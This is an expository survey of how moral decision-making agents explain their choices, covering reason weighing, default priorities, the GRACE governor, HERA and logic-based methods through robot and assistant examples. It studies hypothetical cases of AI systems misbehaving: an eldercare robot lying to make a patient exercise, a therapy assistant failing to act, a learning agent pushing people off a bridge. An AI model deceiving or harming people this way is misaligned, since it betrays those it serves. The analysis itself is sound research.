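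The hospital robot from the argument about trust uses its existing rule as the filter. It must answer urgent requests, and it must recharge if a request is minor and the battery is too low for the trip. In every other case it may answer or recharge, and it chooses whichever has the higher expected utility.

The filter works only if the robot knows whether the request is urgent, and it doesn't. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the filter with a procedure that takes every possibility into account.

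### Weighing reasons by their probability

The procedure has three steps:

1. *Case distinction.* The robot lists every state of the world that is compatible with what it knows. For each state, and each principle that applies in it, the robot constructs an argument that certain options are permissible.
2. *Reason aggregation.* Each argument provides a reason for the options it permits. The force of that reason is the probability of the state times the relevance of the principle. Relevance is a number that designers assign, and it must be higher for higher-ranked principles. The robot adds up the forces for each option.
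3. *Final choice.* The robot adds each option's expected utility to its total force and performs the option with the highest sum.

The arguments form a graph with three layers, one for each step, and the forces are the weights on its links. The robot stores the graph so that someone can later see what supported each option.

Baum and colleagues give no figures for the hospital robot, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the robot has a low battery and estimates a 0.1 chance of an emergency and a 0.9 chance of a minor task. The principle about emergencies has a relevance of 100, and the principle about saving power has a relevance of 5.

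Force for answering: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Force for recharging: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

The robot leaves expected utility aside and answers, although the request is probably minor. If the designers had given emergencies a relevance of 30, the force for answering would be 3 and the robot would recharge.

The robot could use this graph to tell a nurse its estimate of the chance of an emergency and what would have changed its choice. With relevances of 100 and 5, the two forces are equal when the chance of an emergency is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A robot that estimated a 2% chance would leave to recharge.

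Designers also have to decide how far relevances can trade off against each other. If relevances are ordinary numbers, several lower-ranked principles can together outweigh a higher-ranked one. Baum and colleagues mention infinite weights for designers who want a principle to prevail however unlikely it is to apply. But any request might be an emergency, so a robot that gave emergencies infinite weight would never recharge while a request was waiting.

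### Adding moral force to usefulness

The last step is the most questionable, because it adds moral force to expected utility. Baum and colleagues prefer this to filtering first, since a negligible difference in moral force could then exclude a far more useful option. They think of reasons as forces that push an agent toward an option, and forces combine by addition. Their own example compares two options:

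| Option | Moral force | Expected utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 3 | 21 | 54 |
| Second | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Adding the two quantities selects the first option. Multiplying them would select the second, because a product penalises an imbalance between them. Baum and colleagues do not want to penalise imbalance, though they regard the question as unsettled. But adding would also favour an option with the opposite imbalance, a moral force of 3 and a utility of 18, over the balanced one.

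If the hospital robot assigns a utility of 2 to answering and 8 to recharging, the sums of moral force and utility are 12 and 12.5, so it recharges even though the moral reasons favoured answering. If the designers double both relevances, to 200 and 10, an emergency still counts twenty times as much as saving power, but the sums become 22 and 17, and the robot answers. The result depends on how the designers matched the scale for relevance to the scale for utility, and Baum and colleagues give no method for matching them. Multiplying moral force by utility would avoid this problem, since doubling both forces doubles both products. But it would fail with negative utilities, because more moral force behind an option would lower its product.

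This affects what the robot can honestly tell the nurse. If it recharges with sums of 12 and 12.5, one of its reasons is that the request was probably minor, but it would have gone to the patient on the moral reasons alone. A faithful explanation has to say separately that the moral reasons favoured answering and that the robot put the usefulness of recharging above them. A hospital that heard this would probably want to change the weights.

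Baum and colleagues concede that their method makes strong guarantees practically impossible. Nobody can verify that the robot will attempt a rescue whenever there is the smallest hope, because a more probable case under a less important principle may outweigh it. They claim only that the robot's behaviour is always "justifiable", meaning that it chooses the option with the highest sum and that at least one principle permits that option in at least one possible state. The second condition is very weak, since answering and recharging both meet it when the battery is low and the robot is unsure about the request. For applications such as autonomous weapons, Baum and colleagues would let the filter override usefulness, even if this sometimes left the system with no permissible option.

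They also leave open how to extract a usable explanation from the graph. If ten yes-or-no facts are unknown, there can be 1,024 possible states, each with an argument for every principle that applies in it. The robot could report only the arguments that contributed most to the difference between its choice and the alternative the nurse asks about. That would suit people's preference for contrastive answers with one or two causes. But if a choice depends on hundreds of unlikely cases that each contribute a little, no short list would account for it.

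The method also requires probabilities, which could come from past statistics, for instance. A hospital may have these for emergencies, but an eldercare robot is unlikely to have a probability that a particular patient's refusal is a considered decision.

### Ranking reasons without numbers

Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) represents a reason as a default rule, which leads from a fact to an action unless something prevents it. A *default theory* consists of facts, default rules and a priority order on the rules. The order need not rank every pair of rules. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, use such a theory to decide which actions a learning agent may take.

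Suppose an eldercare robot has two rules. *Respect* requires it to leave the patient undisturbed if she has refused a dose, and *Notify* requires it to call the nurse if missing the dose is dangerous. If the patient refuses a dose that is dangerous to miss, the robot cannot follow both rules, because calling the nurse would disturb her.

Horty's method tests sets of rules to see whether a reasoner could consistently act on them. Given a candidate set, it classifies each rule in the theory:

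- A rule is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts and the conclusions of the set.
- It is *conflicted* if the facts and those conclusions exclude what it recommends.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority recommends something incompatible.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

If the binding rules are exactly the rules in the candidate set, that set is a *proper scenario*, and the robot may act on it. With two rules, there are four candidate sets to test.

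| Candidate set | Binding rules without a priority | Binding rules if *Notify* ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rule | *Respect* and *Notify* | *Notify* |
| *Respect* | *Respect* (proper) | None |
| *Notify* | *Notify* (proper) | *Notify* (proper) |
| Both rules | None | None |

Without a priority, the robot has two proper scenarios, and the agent in the 2024 paper would choose one at random. The priority leaves only the scenario in which the robot calls the nurse. The robot can then explain that missing this drug is dangerous and that it ranks avoiding that danger above leaving her undisturbed. Her refusal still counts as a reason, and the robot would have to follow it again if it could message the nurse silently.

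Ranking reasons makes explanations shorter than weighing them does. Lower-ranked reasons can never add up to defeat a higher-ranked one, so the robot never has to report a total. But the rules do not account for differences of degree. Once the robot classifies a missed dose as dangerous, *Notify* applies in the same way whether the chance of harm is 5% or 95%.

### Learning a priority from a correction

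The agent in *Acting for the Right Reasons* uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The default theory supplies a shield that removes any action incompatible with the agent's obligations before the agent chooses. The agent starts without moral rules and learns them from a *moral judge*, who responds to a wrong action by saying what the agent should have done and why.

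The agent must deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simple simulated world. People may fall into the water and drown, and the agent may push someone in if it moves onto an occupied part of the bridge. Suppose it has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but has not ranked these rules. Someone is drowning, and another person blocks the way. The agent picks a rule at random and waits. The judge tells the agent that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above every rule it was following when it waited. If it had not already had the rescue rule, it would have added that too.

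A nurse could give this kind of correction without knowing any logic, but the agent infers more from it than she said. If it was acting on two rules, it ranks the new reason above both, even if only one of them conflicted with it. A later explanation that relied on the new reason outranking the other rule would cite a comparison she never made.

Inconsistent corrections are another problem, which Baum and colleagues leave for future research. If one nurse corrects a robot for calling and another corrects it for not calling, each rule is ranked above the other, so each defeats the other and neither can be binding.

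### Permitted types of action in GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents of almost any design, including assistants based on large language models. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned Containment) divides the agent's decision among three components. A moral module uses default rules to derive the permitted types of action, such as reporting a risk. A decision-making module, which contains the original agent, selects a concrete step, such as dialling a number. A guard then blocks the step if it does not belong to a permitted type. Reasons usually concern types of action; for example, a therapist has a reason to protect a patient's privacy, but not to produce one particular string of words.

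A person or committee acting as adviser corrects the system by naming the act, the type of act expected and the reason. The moral module has access to what it had permitted, so it can determine whether it derived the wrong permissions or the other components failed to follow the right ones. An accident investigator would need the same information.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical therapy assistant that has two rules. It should protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second rule ranks higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Only the first rule applies, because his location is private and he has expressed no wish. The moral module therefore permits only protecting his location, so the assistant cannot get help to him and does nothing.

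If someone asked why it did nothing, the assistant could truthfully reply that it was protecting his privacy. That is a bad reason to do nothing, but because the answer is faithful to the assistant's reasoning, the adviser can see which rule is missing. The adviser tells the assistant that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The assistant adds a rule about reporting foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy.

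The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. This triggers all three rules. Reporting the risk takes priority over privacy, but the theory does not rank reporting against following his wishes. The moral module therefore permits both, and the decision-making module chooses between them. It might base the choice on how serious the risk is, or whether an intervention would succeed.

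Jahn and colleagues present this as a good use of the underlying agent's abilities, but it leaves a serious gap in the explanation, because the component that makes the most important choice may be a neural network with no recorded reasons. If the assistant makes no report and cites the patient's wish as its reason, that explains only why it was permitted not to report. It would be safer to treat an unranked conflict like this as a reason to bring in a person.

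The adviser could fill the gap by ranking foreseeable harm above wishes, but that priority would apply to every harm the rule covers. An eldercare robot with the same ranking might report a competent woman for refusing a minor drug. The adviser would have to narrow the condition, perhaps to serious harm, and someone would have to decide what counts as serious. Priorities also don't determine whom to help when two people are in danger and the assistant can attend to only one, because both dangers fall under the same rule and GRACE doesn't rank different applications of one rule.

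### What the prototypes showed

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that GRACE is feasible. They have not yet evaluated how much GRACE reduces performance, how reliable it is or how well it can use advice from real people. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) gives detailed results for an early version of the reinforcement learning implementation, which worked in the bridge world with a program acting as the judge.

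The agent learned both reasons and the priority the judge taught, which ranked rescuing people above not pushing anyone off the bridge. Someone was in the water in 631 of 1,000 test episodes, and the agent completed a rescue in all of them. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, which matches the 44 episodes in which it detected a conflict. Dargasz compared it with an agent that learned from a single weighted reward for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. That agent completed a rescue in all 874 episodes where someone was in the water, and it pushed nobody. Fewer of the reason-based agent's episodes had someone in the water largely because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

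The agent without explicit reasons behaved better because it had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. The 2024 design, however, treats two obligations as conflicting whenever no single next step serves both. The reason-based agent could truthfully explain that it pushed someone because it ranks rescue higher, but it did not have to choose between the two obligations. Anyone who assesses such an explanation should also ask why the agent treated them as incompatible.

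Dargasz defends the priority by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat. This is reasonable, but the agent also kept to the priority when the odds changed. In one set of 1,000 trials, each starting with the dilemma, a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone in, and a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. The agent completed 761 rescues and pushed someone into the water 456 times. When the chance of drowning rose to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 times. It would have given the same reason in both sets of trials. An agent that weighed reasons by probability could have changed its choice if it had known the odds.

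The prototype also showed that an agent can reason as the judge does without behaving as the judge expects. The judge supplies the reasons, but the agent learns from separate rewards how to act on them. The judge took the rule against pushing to mean that the agent should stay off the bridge while someone was on it, but the agent learned only to avoid colliding with the person.

A more serious mismatch occurred when Dargasz moved a stationary person from one bridge to another without retraining the agent. The network that predicts collisions did not detect the new danger. The agent pushed someone off in 438 of 1,000 episodes and registered no conflict in any of them. Its moral reasoning had not changed, so an explanation based only on that reasoning would not have revealed the fault.

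### Norms from several stakeholders

The prototype had a single judge, but a robot in someone's home also has to take account of its manufacturer and the law. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an architecture in which each stakeholder contributes norms and the values behind them. The system turns these into arguments that can attack one another, much as in the Andersons' robot.

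In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana where this is illegal and must decide whether to alert the police. Under the parents' norms, the house should tell them but not the police. The manufacturer's norms also count against calling the police, to protect customers' privacy, while the legal norms require a call. The teenager argues that medical use would not be illegal, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats this argument without any ranking of values. This leaves two consistent positions, the law's and the one that the parents and the manufacturer share.

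The system chooses between them using a ranking of values, with legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. It compares sets of values by a rule called the democratic principle. One set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. The law's position wins, and the house calls the police. The system's explanation covers how this conclusion follows from the observation and the norms, why the law's position prevailed, and which argument defeated each objection.

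The name "democratic" is misleading here because, when all the values stand in one order, the principle just compares the highest value on each side. Legality therefore decides, even though two stakeholders agree against the law. If responsibility ranked above legality, the parents would win. Under an alternative, the elitist principle, the comparison depends on the lowest value on each side. Both sides include health, so they tie. A complete explanation would therefore have to give both the order of values and the principle for comparing sets.

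A later version of Jiminy relies less on ranking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system that first checks whether the relations among the arguments resolve the dilemma, and then whether combining the stakeholders' norms does. Only if both fail does it use context-sensitive rules to decide which stakeholder takes precedence. The system could then report the stage at which it settled the dispute, so that a patient it overruled would know whether to dispute the robot's observation of an untouched pill or the precedence given to the care service.

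### Whether the explanation only moves the judgment

In all these designs, the explanation ends with a comparison that the system cannot explain. The hospital robot answers because an emergency counts twenty times as much as saving power, and the smart home calls the police because legality comes first. A critic could object that the designers have only moved the unexplained judgment from the action to a weight or a priority. Liao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They assume that the order of values is given and expect certification authorities to supply it. They add that settling the order may require another layer of argumentation, but that layer could need priorities of its own.

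Supporters reply that people can contest the comparison once it is explicit, and Jahn and colleagues treat this ability as one of the main advantages of GRACE. The reply is largely convincing. A nurse asked why a serious danger outweighs a wish to be left alone will also run out of reasons. Because one comparison affects many decisions, a successful objection to it can correct all of them. Weights are harder to dispute than priorities, since a relevance of 100 means nothing to a patient, but she can have a view on whether a 5% chance of an emergency should keep the robot from recharging.

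The reply would be weaker for the design in Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), *Reasonable Machines*, in which a governor searches for reasons to justify an action after an opaque system has chosen it. They compare the system to people who act on intuition and find reasons afterwards, and they argue that society can ignore the original motive if the actions and the reasons meet its standards. A successful objection to one of the governor's rules could change which actions it accepts, but not why the opaque system proposed them, unless developers also used the governor's results to retrain that system, as Benzmüller and Lomfeld suggest. In the weighing and ranking designs, the disputed comparison helped to produce the decision, so revising it can change the next decision directly.

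Even there, people may lack what they need to contest a priority. The adviser's correction includes a reason for the expected act, but not why that reason should rank higher. "Because the person was drowning" supports a rescue without explaining why drowning matters more than the danger to the person on the bridge. Engineers could improve this by storing each priority with the case that led to it, the adviser's name and a sentence on why the other reason was ranked lower.

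A person who disagrees with the ranking also needs a way to get it changed. In GRACE the adviser has the final say, and the patient is usually not the adviser. If the eldercare robot tells her that it ranks the danger of a missed dose above her refusal, she knows what to object to. But unless the care service passes her objection to the adviser, the robot will rank the two reasons the same way the next time she refuses.

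## Explaining from plans, causal models and rules, and choosing a method

The agents described so far compare moral reasons directly and explain a choice by reporting the comparison. Many autonomous systems instead use a hierarchy of plans, a model of causes and effects, or a set of logical rules. Each supports a different explanation of the same action, so the engineer's choice among them also determines which questions the system can answer.

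### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Many programmers build autonomous systems as belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as the agent's view of the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. It defines desires as the states the agent aims for, and intentions as desires the agent has checked are achievable.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues summarise a method they published in 2021 for explaining what such an agent does. In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann's office has good free coffee, but only when Ann is in. The shop has the best coffee but charges for it. In a *goal tree*, the goal of getting coffee branches into these three options, each with a condition for its use, and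 each option branches into steps such as going to the shop and paying. The tree also records the quality, cost and distance of each option, and how Jo ranks those three factors by importance.

Suppose Jo has money, a staff card is available and Ann is out, and he goes to the shop. To explain this, a program works through the tree and collects four kinds of reason:

- *Beliefs* cover the condition that made the option available (he had money) and the conditions that ruled out others (Ann was not in her office).
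- *Valuings*, which are attitudes for or against an action or its outcome, explain why he rejected an option that was available. He prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.
- *Desires* are the goals above the action in the tree. The program leaves out "he wanted coffee", because "he wanted coffee from the shop" is more informative.
- *Links* connect a step to a later one that it makes possible. He paid in order to get the coffee.

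Engineers could build a similar tree for the refused dose. The options would be warning the patient, calling the nurse and leaving her alone, and the criteria would be protection from harm and respect for her wishes instead of quality and cost. The valuing would then express a moral reason, much as the duty scores do in the value-driven agent.

The links would need more care, because the tree records which steps enable others, and a step can enable a later one without being taken for that purpose. Suppose the engineers require the robot to warn the patient before it may call the nurse. Under the rule for links, the program would report that the robot warned the patient in order to call the nurse, although the warning was meant to make the call unnecessary.

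Two surveys tested which explanations people prefer. In the first, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee choice. They favoured one that combined valuings with beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee concretely with the alternatives. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or a goal and the beliefs that made it achievable, ranked lower.

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) reports the second survey, about a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. An explanation that included a valuing had about eleven times the odds of being preferred. Beliefs raised the odds by 127% and desires by 72%, while links lowered them by 69%. Only the longest of the five explanations contained links, so people may have disliked its length rather than the links.

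This is encouraging for moral explanations, because they would present a duty as a valuing. But nobody in the surveys seriously disagreed with the valuing itself. A patient who hears that the robot values her safety above her wishes may dislike the explanation because it is perfectly clear.

The full list of reasons for an action can get long. Suppose Jo uses his own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. In Winikoff's later version of the method, the full answer to why he got his own card has six parts. The answer to a contrastive question, such as why he got it instead of borrowing a colleague's, has only two parts, that he had a card and that he preferred using it. The program drops the goals that both actions would have served and keeps what matters from the point where they diverge. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the median length of the contrastive answers stopped growing once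 the full answer had more than about ten parts.

A wrong guess about the alternative can make the short answer useless. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive explanation compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation, and he thinks this may be because tossing was not the alternative they had in mind.

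Others are extending the approach. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari construct contrastive answers from a record of what the agent did and the conditions in its plans. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues also consider the engineers who build the agents.

### One verdict under two principles

A goal tree contains one ranking of options. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) think a robot should know several ethical principles, partly so that it can hesitate and ask people when the principles conflict. HERA, their software library for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", judges actions by a causal model. The model lists the available actions, their consequences and the equations that connect them. It also gives each consequence a number for how good or bad it is,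 and specifies what the agent would intend by each action.

One test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which would send it onto a side track where it would kill one person. The model assigns -5 to the five deaths and 5 to their absence, and -1 to the one person's death and 1 to its absence. The bystander who throws the switch intends the five to survive.

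The *utilitarian principle* permits an action if no alternative has a higher total:

Throwing the switch: -1 + 5 = 4

Refraining: 1 - 5 = -4

The *principle of double effect* permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent does not intend anything bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good.
5. The good consequences outweigh the bad ones.

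Throwing the switch meets all the conditions. The condition about means takes the most work to check. The program models a case in which the switch is thrown but the one person survives, and checks whether the five still live. They do, because the trolley has left their track either way, so the one person's death is a side effect.

Both principles therefore permit throwing the switch, but for different reasons. Utilitarianism permits it because no other option has a higher total utility, while double effect permits it because the death is neither intended nor a means to the good outcome, and the good outweighs it. Two changes to the case, which are not in the paper, show why this difference matters.

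| Change to the case | Utilitarian principle | Double effect |
|---|---|---|
| The side track loops back, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person | Permits throwing the switch, since the totals are the same | Forbids it, because the death is now the means of saving the five |
| The bystander could also pull a brake that saves all six | Forbids throwing the switch, since 4 is less than 6 | Still permits it, because none of the five conditions looks at alternatives |

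Someone who knows only that a robot approved of throwing the switch could not predict its verdict in either variation. The principles also agree less than they seem to. The utilitarian principle forbids refraining, while Lindner and colleagues write that double effect permits it but mark double effect as not applicable in their table.

In another of their cases, an eldercare robot falsely tells Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The lie gets him to exercise, and he becomes healthier. The utilitarian principle permits the lie, but the principle of double effect forbids it because his false belief is the means to his health. Their prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can explain the failed condition by saying that lying "would mean to utilize a bad means".

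The refused dose shows how much such verdicts depend on the model. A warning works by putting some pressure on the patient. Suppose designers give this pressure a value of -1, overriding her wishes by calling the nurse -2, and avoiding the harm of a missed dose 5. The utilitarian totals are 4 for the warning and 3 for the call, so the robot should warn her. Double effect forbids the warning, because the pressure is what gets her to take the pill. It permits the call, provided that the nurse's visit would help whether or not the patient minded it. Most people would find it odd to override her wishes because a warning would be too manipulative. Designers could avoid this result by giving mild pressure a value of 0, but then the explanation would no longer include the pressure.

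HERA's test for causes can also produce explanations that are true of the model but hard to accept. In a third case, a boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throw the biggest person overboard. The principle of double effect permits this because he would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's definition throwing him into the sea does not cause his death.

The robot may lack information about what people value. Lindner and colleagues let it hold several models at once, each with a probability, and update those probabilities when it observes someone praising or condemning an outcome. In their deliberately absurd test, the robot starts with no information about whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. When someone praises a cake, the probability it assigns to baking being permissible rises from 0.5 to 0.8 under double effect. It stays at 0.5 under the utilitarian principle,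 because that judgment also depends on whether killing would be better. The utilitarian probability reaches 0.8 only after someone also condemns a death. A care robot that learned this way could give a nurse its estimate of the probability that a warning was acceptable, and the observations behind that estimate.

### Sufficient and necessary reasons

HERA reaches a verdict by checking whether a logical formula is true, but the whole formula would make a poor explanation. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney extract the parts that matter. A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. A *necessary reason* is a minimal condition without which the verdict would have been different. The most concise explanations usually come from a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one.

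In their example, a trolley is heading for person 1, and a bystander could pull a lever to send it toward person 2 on the other track. A do-no-harm principle, which forbids causing anything bad, permits the bystander to refrain. The extracted reason is that refraining does not cause the death of person 1. A deontological principle, which is based only on the act itself, also permits refraining, and the reason is that refraining is not morally bad. Person 1's family could dispute the do-no-harm answer by arguing that letting someone die is a way of causing the death, but to dispute the deontological answer they would have to argue that refraining was wrong in itself.

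Sometimes no single fact is necessary for a decision. If the lever would kill two people, either death is enough to forbid pulling it, so neither is necessary. The same is true when a patient refuses two drugs that are both dangerous to miss. The robot cannot truthfully tell her that it would not have intervened if she had taken the heart pill. It has to say that either refusal would have been enough for it to intervene.

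Finding the reasons can also be slow. Lindner and Möllney report that it took several minutes under double effect on an ordinary desktop computer, even for this small case, because the program lists every minimal set and there may be exponentially many. They expected better algorithms to help. Until then, a robot that has to start answering within three seconds would need to work out its reasons in advance.

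They also mention an objection that matters for a care robot. In an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, someone visits a friend in hospital. The friend would find it chilling to hear "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad", even if it were true. HERA's reasons show that an action is permissible, but a patient who asks why the robot warned her usually wants to know the reasons in favour of warning her.

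### Rules and proofs

In a logic program, the explanation can simply be the proof. Such a program consists of facts and rules, and it derives a conclusion from them. An invented version for the refused dose might have these two rules:

- Warn the patient if she refused a drug, the drug is dangerous to miss, and she is *not* known to have had a warning or a doctor's permission to skip it.
- A drug is dangerous to miss if it treats a heart condition.

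If the patient refuses her heart pill, the proof derives the danger from the type of drug, then derives the warning from the danger and the refusal. Dyoub and colleagues think people can easily understand rules like these. They also point out that ethical rules can have exceptions, which this kind of logic handles well.

In a logic program, "not" means that a claim can't be proven true, and the program then treats the claim as false. The robot may therefore warn the patient partly because nobody entered her doctor's permission into its records. An explanation should mention that the robot assumed there was no permission, since the patient may be the only person in the room who can correct this.

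*Deontic logic* adds symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Dyoub and colleagues consider it suitable for ethical systems that resemble laws, but less so for those that judge actions by their consequences. One project they survey used it to compare ethical codes for robots that look after two hospital patients, one who depends on life support and one who needs a very costly painkiller. Under the harshest code, the robots would end the life support to obtain organs for five people and delay the painkiller to save resources. Under the most benevolent, they would do neither. A theorem prover works out what each code implies, so people can see the results before choosing a code for the robots. If the robots' reasoning fails, they are meant to stop and ask for guidance.

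The choice of logic matters too. In standard deontic logic, an obligation to call the nurse and an obligation not to call her contradict each other, although people often face conflicting obligations. Benzmüller and Lomfeld propose building on LogiKEy, a framework that translates many such logics into one more general logic, so that engineers can test the same norms under different logics.

Liao and colleagues object that some people cannot follow logical proofs, but this objection has less force against the two rules above than against a program with hundreds. Dennis and Fisher grant that such derivations can be hard to follow, although logic programs are meant to resemble human reasoning. Translating a proof into plain English would only partly help, because every premise in a proof has equal standing. The time the dose was due appears beside the danger to the patient's heart, and the reader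 has to work out which one matters. The remedy is to present only part of the proof, for example the premises that would not also support leaving her alone.

Proofs have an advantage over argument graphs in some cases. Dyoub and colleagues report that others had used arguments to represent a dilemma about a group of people with diabetes, and that the computer scientist Marek Sergot reworked it. He thought the argument-based version did not work well and would not scale to larger problems, and instead used conditional commands that allow exceptions.

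### Governors and proofs about all behaviour

An ethical governor is a separate module that checks actions proposed by the rest of the system. Dennis and Fisher credit the first one to Ronald Arkin's group, who designed it for autonomous weapons. It intercepted any action that involved lethal force and vetoed those that broke a prohibition or failed to meet an obligation. Arkin and a colleague later adapted the idea to health care. Parkinson's disease can make a patient's face hard to read, which strains relations with caregivers. They designed the new governor to step in when it detected signs of trouble, such as raised voices.

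A governor makes it easy to explain why the system did not do something, because the explanation can cite the rule that blocked the action. It helps much less in explaining why the system chose one of the actions that remained. If the governor in a care robot allows both a warning and silence, the explanation for the warning has to come from the part of the robot that proposed it.

Dennis and Fisher also describe ETHAN, a BDI agent that ranks plans by the ethical concerns they violate. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* explains how it compares two plans. It sets aside the violations they share, and the plan with the most serious remaining violation is worse. If their most serious remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. In her example, an unmanned aircraft chooses to turn left and damage itself and airport equipment rather than turn right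 and risk hitting people, or continue and risk colliding with a manned aircraft.

The researchers then applied *model checking*, in which a program examines everything an agent could do in a formal model. If an agent has beliefs about whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path, the program checks all four combinations. For the aircraft, they varied which concerns the plans violated and checked that the agent always chose the least bad plan. They also varied which plans were available and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.

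It would be useful to check that the eldercare robot never reports a refusal to the nurse without first warning the patient. Because the robot's perceptions are yes-or-no, there are few enough situations for a program to check them all. If an ethicist rescored the actions in a way that made the robot skip the warning, the check would reveal this before the robot entered anyone's home, whereas an explanation would reveal it only after the robot had first reported a patient without warning them.

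But the proof would not help a patient who had swallowed her pill when the robot believed she had refused it, because the proof takes the robot's beliefs as given and shows what it will do. An explanation that mentions the supposed refusal lets her correct the mistake. She also learns from it what counted in favour of the warning, whereas the proof shows only that the robot followed its rules.

Both can be correct while the values behind them are badly chosen. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate its residents. Turning on the lights and people leaving the house each have a value of -1, while people being safe has a value of 10. Being able to see has a value of 0 or 2, depending on context. People can leave only if they can see, and the home may act only if the consequences are positive on balance.

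With these figures, the home could go wrong during a fire at night. Suppose being able to see counts for 0 and the home judges each action separately. Turning on the lights scores -1. An evacuation in the dark achieves nothing and scores 0. The home therefore does neither, although doing both would score -1 - 1 + 10 = 8. It could explain each refusal accurately, and a model checker could prove that it always follows its principle. Someone has to check a different property to find the fault, such as whether people always get out when there is a fire. Dennis recommends sanity checks of this kind, along with checks of legal constraints and particular scenarios.

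Engineers can combine proofs with records of what a robot did. Dennis describes a system, published by Paul Bremner and colleagues in 2019, that connects a verified ethical layer to a physical robot. A simulation predicts the outcomes of the robot's options, a decision module compares them, and an ethical black box keeps a record. The ethical layer can also generate its own options. A proof about the decision module covers situations that have not yet occurred, while the record helps people reconstruct past events.

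### Influences and reasons

The methods so far require someone to represent goals, values or rules. Most decisions by neural networks come without such a representation, but two popular techniques can explain them without one. *Feature attribution* assigns each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output.

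Many attribution tools use Shapley values, which come from game theory. These tools add the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each input makes to the output. Suppose a robot warns a patient if she has refused her pill and has not yet had a warning. Adding the refusal changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, because the robot gives a warning only when both conditions hold. The refusal therefore scores 0.5, as does the absence of an earlier warning.

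The scores are correct, but they do not distinguish between the refusal, which is part of what makes a warning appropriate, and the absence of an earlier warning, which only means that the robot has not already tried one. The harm that the warning is meant to prevent has no score because it is not an input. The patient's autonomy, which was a reason against the warning but was outweighed, has no score either.

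The scores also cannot distinguish a robot that warns the patient to protect her from one that bluffs because threats are convenient. If both issue warnings in the same situations, any method that only compares inputs with outputs will give them identical scores. The tool identifies what influenced the robot's output, but an influence becomes a reason only in light of some aim or value.

Attribution would come closer to a moral explanation if engineers applied it to duty scores instead of raw perceptions. It could then show that harm counted in favor of the warning and that autonomy counted against it. But engineers would first have to build an agent that uses duties, and such an agent can report its ranking directly.

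Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. "If you had taken the pill, I would not have warned you" is useful to a patient who wants to avoid warnings, but it does not explain why the robot warns her about a missed pill. A program that looks for the smallest change that would have prevented the warning might equally tell her that she would have avoided it if she had already had one, which is true but does not help her.

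Lindner and Möllney note that counterfactual explanations are closely related to HERA's necessary reasons, since both identify what would have changed the result. A generic counterfactual changes inputs such as a sensor reading, whereas a necessary reason concerns whether the action causes a death or whether a consequence is bad, which people can argue about in moral terms.

Knowing what influenced a decision is still useful when a factor should have had no influence, as with April's college in the hiring example. An auditor who wants to know whether a patient's accent affects how often a care robot calls the nurse can find out by changing the accent and checking whether the number of calls changes. The robot's account of its duties would be a poor source, because it would not show the accent's effect on the robot's perceptions.

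### Choosing a method

No single method meets every requirement for explaining the refused dose. A goal tree, argumentation and ranked defaults can each supply the patient's answer, and a contrastive filter can shorten it. The nurse's alert also needs probabilities. Before selling the robot, the manufacturer should run a model checker and look for improper influences on its decisions.

If a neural network makes the robot's decisions and nobody intends to rebuild it, the manufacturer can still add a governor, attribution scores and counterfactuals. The manufacturer should then promise that the robot will tell patients which rules constrain it and what would have changed the outcome, but not that it will give the reasons for its decisions.

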